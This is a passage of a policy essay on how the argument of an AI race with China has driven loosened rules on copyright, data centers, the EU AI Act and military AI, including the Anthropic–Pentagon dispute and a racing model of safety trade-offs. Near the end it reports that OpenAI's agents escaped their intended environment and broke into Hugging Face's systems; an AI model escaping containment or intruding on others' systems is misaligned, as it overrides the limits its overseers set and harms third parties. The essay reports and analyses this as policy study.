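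OpenAI added the race argument in its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, warning that America would lose if only Chinese developers could train on whatever they liked. Trump agreed at the plan's launch in July, saying that companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from, and that China wasn't doing so.

China does have copyright rules for AI. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to respect intellectual property when they train, and in 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI service liable for producing pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. China appears to enforce the training rule loosely, so Trump may be right in practice. But Japan is a better example of a country whose rules put American companies at a disadvantage, because since 2019 its law has let developers train on protected works in most circumstances. An American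 company could cite Japan to make that complaint without invoking an enemy.

American courts have given developers a partial victory for other reasons. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on companies' copying of books to train AI. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use because it turned the books into something very different, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the writers suing it had shown too little evidence that the training hurt their sales. Chhabria added that in many cases such training would be illegal without permission, since a flood of machine-written books could destroy the market for human ones.

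Chhabria also called the claim that copyright would stop the technology "ridiculous", reasoning that if the works are as valuable as developers say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. Anthropic's settlement that September is some evidence for this. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, days after raising $13 billion from investors. The sum was large, but Anthropic could afford it. However, the settlement covers only past piracy of about half a million books. Licenses for everything a model is trained on could cost far more, and startups and universities might struggle most to afford them.

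The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, said in a May 2025 report that it expected some AI training to be fair use and some not. It thought supporting both the technology and the creative industries would best serve American leadership in AI. Trump fired the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. He had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, the day before the report came out, so the report may not have been the reason.

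Congress hasn't granted AI developers an exemption from copyright law. The senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let people sue companies that train AI on their work without consent. Even Trump promised in his December order that copyrights would be "respected" in the national framework he says America needs to win the race. Publishing, music and film are large American industries with lobbyists, and they can claim to be part of the country's strength.

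### Permits for data centers

The race argument is stronger for data centers than for any other case in this section. Computing power is America's main advantage over China, data centers need electricity, and China builds power plants much faster. The Action Plan says American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. A long construction delay would also slow AI development more than a safety review would, because companies can't train models in a data center until it is built.

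Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. For the largest projects, the full study took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to the White House's environmental council. On July 23, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up data centers that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines and plants that serve them. He told agencies to look for categorical exclusions, which let whole classes of projects skip the detailed study. He also told them to offer federal land and simplify permits under the air and water laws.

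Joe Biden had made much the same argument six months earlier, in his last week in office, when he signed an order to build AI data centers on federal land and cited national security and American leadership. But he required developers to bring enough new clean power to match what they used. Trump revoked that order. Both presidents wanted to compete, but they disagreed about energy and climate.

The push for faster permits already had several other causes. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit on most full environmental studies. Trump declared an energy emergency on the first day of his second term, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a study must cover. Many people who care about climate change also want quicker approval, because wind farms and power lines face the same reviews.

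The order probably helps less than its supporters hope. Most data centers stand on private land and need no federal approval, so the 1970 act doesn't apply to them, although it can apply to a power line or gas pipeline they depend on. State and local governments make many of the other decisions. Trump's December order exempted most state rules on data centers from the federal law he wanted, perhaps because his voters dislike living near the centers.

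A faster study also doesn't give a company permission to pollute. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over pollution from an xAI data center (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). Including the Colorado and Minnesota cases, the department sided with xAI three times in about four months, on discrimination, air quality and fake nudes. Possible explanations include a desire to win a race with China, Musk's support for the Republican Party and a general dislike of these rules.

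### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the American version of the argument to European governments at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. He also, as Abiri notes, accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military power, surveillance and propaganda. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

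That same day the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a law it had proposed in 2022 to help people harmed by AI. Someone who sues over such harm usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when only the company knows how its system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the fault had caused the harm.

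Commission officials must have prepared their annual work program before Vance spoke, although the timing made it look as if the Commission had given in to him. They wrote in the program that they were dropping the proposal because they saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments and the European Parliament. It had been stuck for more than two years. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, denied acting under American pressure. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through Parliament, thought the Commission had chosen a "Wild West approach" that would benefit big technology companies.

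Part of the protection survives in a separate 2024 EU law that makes producers liable for defective software as well as defective goods. People can use it to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data. It is little help to someone turned down for a job by a biased system, one of the gaps the directive was meant to fill.

### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's technology laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which changes the dates in the AI Act.

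| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

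Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to help them understand it. Most of the AI Act stops applying to machinery, although the Commission must add matching safety requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. In other areas, the Commission can lift a duty only where another EU law already protects people at least as well.

The preamble doesn't name China, the United States or any other rival. It attributes the delay to late technical standards, which tell companies how to show that they comply, and to national authorities that were not ready. Under the old date, companies would have had to follow rules that nobody had fully explained. That is a good reason for a delay, but official preambles seldom mention political reasons. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked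 for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. Trump had meanwhile threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

The Council, which represents the member governments, was more open about competition. In its announcement, reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cypriot minister called the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union". The announcement traces the reform to two 2024 reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Draghi mainly compared Europe with the United States. He found that Europe had missed most of the growth from the internet, and that American companies had built about 70% of the leading AI models since 2017.

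Draghi's argument was about growth and dependence. He feared that Europeans would become too poor to pay for pensions, clean energy and defense, whereas American officials who invoke China usually mean that a hostile state could gain power over their country. The rival he had most in mind was the United States, an ally. Besides deregulation, he called for several hundred billion euros of extra investment a year.

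Europeans also use the language of survival and of a race. Draghi called slow growth an "existential challenge" and counted defense among the things at stake. At the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the AI race was far from over. But she used the phrase to announce a plan for €200 billion of investment, and the EU still has far stricter AI rules on its books than the United States.

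America and Europe have moved in opposite directions on discrimination. Trump's order treats correcting bias as a threat to truth. The new EU law describes it as a substantial public interest and lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to find and correct bias. They may use it only if other data won't suffice, and must delete it afterward. People get slightly less privacy but better protection against unfair decisions.

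The EU is still negotiating the rest of the omnibus, which would amend the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The Commission's proposal would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Member governments were due to vote on June 29, 2026, but postponed the vote because they disagreed about the content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). More than 120 civil society groups have called the whole package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. That could prove true of the privacy changes, but it is too strong for the AI part as adopted, which mostly delays duties and adds a ban.

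### Why job applicants did worse than record companies

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have a little. A company knows exactly what a compliance program costs, but a woman whose application is rejected by biased software usually never learns of the bias. If she does, she can't easily find the thousands of others in the same position. Even when the total harm is large, there can be nobody at a hearing to speak for the people affected.

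Claims about survival make this worse. When a speaker raises the prospect of Chinese domination, losing the race looks disastrous, while nobody has counted the jobs and apartments that people lose without safeguards. The chance that a rule on tenant screening decides the race must be tiny, but legislators rarely ask about it. A politician who says that fairness for renters matters more than the nation's survival will sound foolish, even when survival is not at stake.

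The protections that did better are defended by identifiable people. Publishers and musicians can hire lawyers, parents of dead teenagers can testify, and residents near a proposed data center can fill a town hall. Party politics also matters, since Republicans and Democrats both want to protect children but disagree about disparate impact. Olson's theory may therefore explain less here than it seems to.

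Supporters of these changes can reply that the rules were flawed, and often they were. Colorado's law defined AI broadly and placed duties on employers and hospitals that had bought software they couldn't inspect. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" and himself "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The EU set deadlines before it had standards, and U.S. federal environmental studies could take longer than building the projects they covered.

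These are good reasons to change a rule, and none of them depends on China. But they support fixing a vague duty, whereas Colorado's legislators removed it altogether. A legislature can fix such a duty by defining it, exempting small firms or allowing more time, which is roughly what the EU did with its high-risk rules.

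## Have limits on military AI been loosened for the same reason?

Some limits on military AI have been loosened for this reason. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited an AI race when he told the Pentagon to remove obstacles to using AI, and he counted testing among them. Google cited global competition when it dropped its promise not to build weapons. But the Pentagon's cuts to weapons testing and civilian protection have other explanations, and nobody has shown that loosening rules to win a race caused the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

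### Who can lift a military limit

Unlike the rules in Colorado and Brussels, which mostly apply to private companies, military limits mainly restrain the government. The officials they restrain can often change them without asking Congress.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. It permits these weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many of them before development and again before use. Under a separate policy, military lawyers check whether each new weapon complies with the laws of war.

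| Limit | Who controls it | Change since 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 and other internal rules | Defense Secretary | A new board can waive requirements that aren't in statute | An AI race |
| Independent weapons testing | Congress and the Defense Secretary | Test office cut by about half | Savings and duplication |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Congress and the Defense Secretary | Fewer staff | Probably Hegseth's dislike of restrictions on troops |
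| Google's weapons pledge | Google | Dropped | Global competition and new technology |
| Other companies' usage policies | The companies, by contract | Pentagon demands "any lawful use" | An AI race and objections to limits set by suppliers |

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that independently tests weapons to 46 people, saying this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon also shrank a program begun in 2022 that placed specialists in military headquarters to help prevent and investigate civilian deaths. Hegseth had complained for years that lawyers and restrictive rules kept soldiers from winning, a complaint that doesn't depend on AI or China.

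### Google drops its pledge

Google set limits on its AI work in 2018, after an outcry over its role in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze video. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that the company let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. Google deleted those pledges on February 4, 2025. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

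Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained in a blog post why the company had dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons. They wrote that the technology had evolved quickly since 2018 and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as quoted in *Google scraps promise not to develop AI weapons*. They also wrote that democracies should lead in AI. They use the race narrative without naming a rival, and they don't explain why leadership in AI requires Google to be free to build weapons.

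Competition for customers may better explain the timing of Google's new principles. OpenAI had removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defense agencies that November. Fortune (2025) noted that the principles appeared weeks after Google's chief executive attended Trump's inauguration.

The original pledge had kept Google out of Maven but didn't stop the program, because one company's refusal doesn't limit an army if another supplier will do the job. Palantir took over the work, as Defense One (2026) recounts, and its Maven Smart System later helped plan the strikes on Iran.

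### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy on January 9, one of three memoranda published that day (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). In the strategy, Hegseth argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

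This is the sixth premise of the race argument, that losing would be worse than the harm a safeguard prevents. Hegseth stated it without estimating either harm. He also didn't define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers would take it to mean a system that doesn't reliably do what people want, but in an office memo it could mean only that some departments disagree. He didn't name China, and he described the United States as already ahead of its adversaries.

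Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers", including testing and certification as well as slow contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. That wording is broad enough to cover parts of Directive 3000.09, although Hegseth didn't mention the directive. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He asked for measures of speed, usage and effect on missions, but not of mistakes or civilian harm.

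Some of the barriers should probably be removed. When one service accepts another's finding that a program is secure, it saves time without losing a check, and Hegseth asked for more of this. Waiving the test itself does remove a check. The 30-day deadline could have much the same effect as a waiver, because a tester who needs 60 days must either miss the deadline or stop halfway.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

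Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

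Anthropic says that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. In court, the government argued that a supplier's restrictions could make an operation fail. That concern is reasonable, since a commander needs to know before a battle what the software will refuse to do, but it would be just as serious if China had no AI. An "any lawful use" standard, however, is only as strict as the law, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons and lets agencies buy some personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

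Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, calling one supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. The military remains free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

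Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling may make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

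The ban is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's own strategy, which demands the best models almost as soon as they appear. An official who thought every month was decisive would hesitate to remove a leading supplier over two uses. Hegseth might answer that control over suppliers is worth a short delay, but that would mean speed does not always come first. The Pentagon did have alternatives, since a government brief disclosed that it was using xAI's Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

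### What speed is worth in war

The case for speed is stronger in war than in most civilian disputes. A missile or a swarm of drones may arrive before a person can approve each defensive shot. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Testing can also delay an army more than an AI company, because soldiers have to wait for a weapon until it passes.

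China is pursuing military AI. Its 2019 defense white paper said that war was becoming "intelligentized", and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included many uncrewed aircraft and vessels. As with the bombers flown over Moscow in 1955, the display showed that China has built such machines, but not how many it has or how well they work. Sam Bresnick, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 report and found that Chinese defense experts worried about unreliable systems and poor data. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, describes the US military's two decades of combat data as an advantage that no other military can replicate.

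Untested weapons can also weaken the force that uses them. Before the Second World War, the US Navy skimped on live tests of its Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep and often failed to explode. Crews fought with it for well over a year before the Navy fixed the main faults. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles, killing three people.

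Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to early Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The data became public in 2024, so the software has probably improved since. Ukraine has strong reasons to want faster weapons, but a Ukrainian drone maker told the paper that automatic targeting would hit fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Ukraine's drones can already follow a target that a pilot has chosen, which is much easier than finding one.

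Speed also increases the number of mistakes. If AI halves the share of strikes that go wrong but lets an army carry out three times as many, the number of wrong strikes rises by half. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says that deaths from such strikes often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

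Speed also did not win the war with Iran. The United States and Israel struck 13,000 targets in a month. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment thinks leaders confused the pace of strikes with victory. A war with China could be different, because China could hit back at American ships and bases on a much larger scale, and minutes might matter more. That justifies buying faster defenses, but it also makes it more important to know beforehand that they work.

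### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. ProPublica reports that Trump blamed Iran at first, but American officials have since told reporters that the United States was involved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

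Reports agree most about the outdated intelligence. The school stood on a Revolutionary Guard base, and satellite pictures showed that it had gained new walls and a separate entrance. Human analysts missed the changes, according to the former officers and others who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. These sources thought the base had probably come from a target list the military had compiled over decades. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

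The role of AI is less clear. Albergotti's sources said in March that AI wasn't to blame and might have caught the error, but Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly lists reliance on Maven, old intelligence and fewer civilian-harm staff as causes. These accounts can all be true if people put a wrong entry in a database and Maven passed it on. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes roughly this view, and adds that the fast process left fewer chances to verify the target.

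The time spent reviewing each target is unknown. A single team reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, which seems too short for a careful review. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each, and reviewers may have begun a day or two before the war.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time, scanning and summarizing documents. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have ruled out a strike that a person approved, so we learn little about Minab from the dispute over them.

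To blame the strike on the race argument, an investigator would have to show that officials loosened a particular check because of the race, and that the check would have saved the school. Hegseth's strategy was 50 days old at the time of the strike, and he had given its main projects six months for their first demonstrations. Maven and the faulty target records were much older. American forces had also made deadly mistakes before the strategy existed, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people (Crootof, 2026). The loss of civilian-harm specialists is a more plausible cause, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have cut them because of the race argument.

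The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. Lawmakers demanded that in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not done so by November 26. The most useful details would be how long reviewers had to check the target, whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new satellite pictures, and whether an official waived a check to save time.

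## Can talk of a race create one, and can it support safeguards instead?

American policy affects how hard China competes, though Hegseth assumes in his strategy that the military AI race will continue whatever the United States does. Chip controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to replace American chips, which Beijing had wanted them to do for years, with little success. There is much less evidence that American talk alone has made China's leaders pursue superintelligence. People can also use fear of China to justify safeguards, as several heads of leading AI companies did in 2026.

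### How a false claim can come true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a healthy bank that fails because a rumor of failure sends its customers to withdraw their money. Something similar can happen between states because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. With AI, it could happen like this:

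1. American officials claim that China is racing to dominate the world through AI.
2. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips and loosens the rules on its own companies.
3. Chinese leaders can't tell whether the United States wants to protect itself or to keep China weak, so they prepare for the worse possibility.
4. Beijing spends more on chips and AI, and keeps more of the work secret.
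5. Americans cite the Chinese buildup as proof that the original claim was right.

By the last step the claim is true, even if it was false at the start.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The first condition puts a state that waits in danger, and the second prevents a peaceful state from showing that it is peaceful. AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds software flaws can help fix them or exploit them, and if the dominance doctrine is right, the attacker will have an enormous advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could both think they were ahead, or both think they were behind.

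Jervis also recognized the opposite danger, that restraint can encourage a rival that wants to expand. The security dilemma means that a Chinese buildup is weak evidence of hostile aims, because a frightened government would do much the same, but China could still have such aims.

### Harm with or without a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. The talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people who think they are in a race have less patience for debate about how to use AI well and less reason to work with foreigners. An actual race adds pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. If someone wins, the amount of power they hold is a further problem.

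*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on this paper to warn that talk of a race would lead people to treat ethical considerations as "impediments". Seven years later, Hegseth counted testing among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate. The federal challenge to Colorado's law on biased decisions is another example of harm that can occur without an actual AI race.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

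### A model of racing teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modelled the pressure to cut corners mathematically in "Racing to the Precipice", published as a journal article in 2016. In their model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without a catastrophe, so if the winner chose 0.7, everyone faces a 30% chance of disaster.

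A team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, and losing would be worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. It prefers to lose as long as *e* × *s* is no larger than Δ, so the safest level the leader can choose and still win is

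*s* = Δ / *e*,

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. A narrow lead makes the leader less careful, and so does enmity.

The effect of information is less obvious. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the model gives these chances of catastrophe:

| What the teams know | Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) | Maximum enmity (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own skill | 56% | 67% |
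| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' skill, because they can't tell whether taking a risk would change the result. A leader that learns a rival is just behind knows it has to take more risk to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information increases the danger. But more information isn't always worse, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful and still stay ahead. When enmity between teams is moderate, teams that know everyone's skill are safer than teams that know only their own.

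This suggests that exaggerating a rival's progress can be dangerous. With moderate enmity, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, leaving a 20% chance of disaster. If officials convince the leader that it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80% even though the rival hasn't changed. Chip controls could help by widening the lead, but a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave everyone as safe as before.

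In the model, the most skilled team still wins if every team must use the same safety level. If the rule applies only to the leader, a close rival may move ahead, which is what proponents of the race argument fear. The model leaves out governments, treaties, theft and second chances, and it assumes that every precaution slows a team down, so its percentages aren't forecasts.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes a role-playing strategy game, Intelligence Rising, that gave a different picture of who would be reckless. Players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize AI that does what people intend, and played China as at least as careful as the United States. Players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. These results show what players expected of China, not what China would do. The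 organizers came away much more worried that a race could lead to war.

### Did American actions change China's?

If talk of a race is self-fulfilling, Chinese policy should change in response to American claims or policies. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush among Chinese companies to build chatbots. The following April, the Politburo called for attention both to developing general AI and to preventing its risks, and regulators published draft rules for chatbots. But China was responding to a product, and would probably have done so even if no American had spoken of a race. Jinghan Zeng's finding that Beijing also securitizes AI suggests Chinese officials can use American progress in much the same way Wang and Altman used China's.

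The case of chips is stronger, but it faces a serious objection. China wanted to stop depending on foreign chips long before Washington restricted them, so American controls can't have caused that desire. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. In 2016 Xi called dependence on others for core technology the country's greatest hidden danger.

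The controls do seem to have changed what Chinese companies did. The companies had kept buying from Nvidia because its chips were better than domestic ones. Once the controls cut them off from Nvidia's best products, they needed Chinese suppliers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under license, as it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing also retaliated in 2023 by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

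This part of the spiral looks real, but it doesn't prove the controls were a mistake. China is still far short of computing power, and without the controls it might have been much closer to having enough.

Talk alone, however, doesn't appear to have provoked a Chinese race to superintelligence. Three days after the American AI Action Plan declared a race for "global dominance" in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organizers had scheduled the conference long before, and offering to cooperate is also a way to compete for influence. But Beijing's AI+ Initiative, which followed in August, was about adoption and didn't mention AGI.

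Rendall and colleagues don't yet see in AI the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but they worry that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of an AI race takes hold.

### What follows if the race is real

Someone who fully believes in the race has good reasons to want certain safeguards, most clearly security against theft. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if China can steal American models and research, an American project to reach superintelligence first would help China get there too. Good security at AI companies matters more if the technology is more decisive.

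Testing has a similar justification. Officials who fear that an enemy could use a model to attack power grids need to know whether it can, preferably before its release. The government acted on this concern in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A law meant for competition with foreign powers held up American models more firmly than Trump's voluntary reviews could. The United States was still ahead in December, which is some evidence that delaying a model's release by weeks doesn't lose the race.

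Intense rivalry can also be a reason for limits on both sides. In a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. They compared several powers doing this to "global Russian roulette". The warning came from people who take China seriously, since Schmidt and Wang had done as much as almost anyone to spread the race claim in Washington.

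Each side would need to check that the other was keeping any such limits. Satellites made the first agreements on nuclear missiles possible in 1972 by letting both sides count launchers, and analysts can already estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. But a photograph doesn't show what the chips are computing. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that limits on computing power could work forever, since better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. They think joint research on AI safety is more achievable, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to keep control of it.

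### The companies ask for a speed limit

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures, including some from chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

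The letter explains that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. Opponents of safeguards also recognize that slowing down alone is a disadvantage, but they conclude that nobody should slow down. The signers instead conclude that everyone needs the same restraint, as the racing model also suggests.

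The calls became more urgent after OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused some work on frontier models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

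Dario Amodei published a plan the same month, which he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under the plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would together control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its chip controls. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call to slow frontier development. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were more divided.

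In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace development across the whole frontier. He suggested making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

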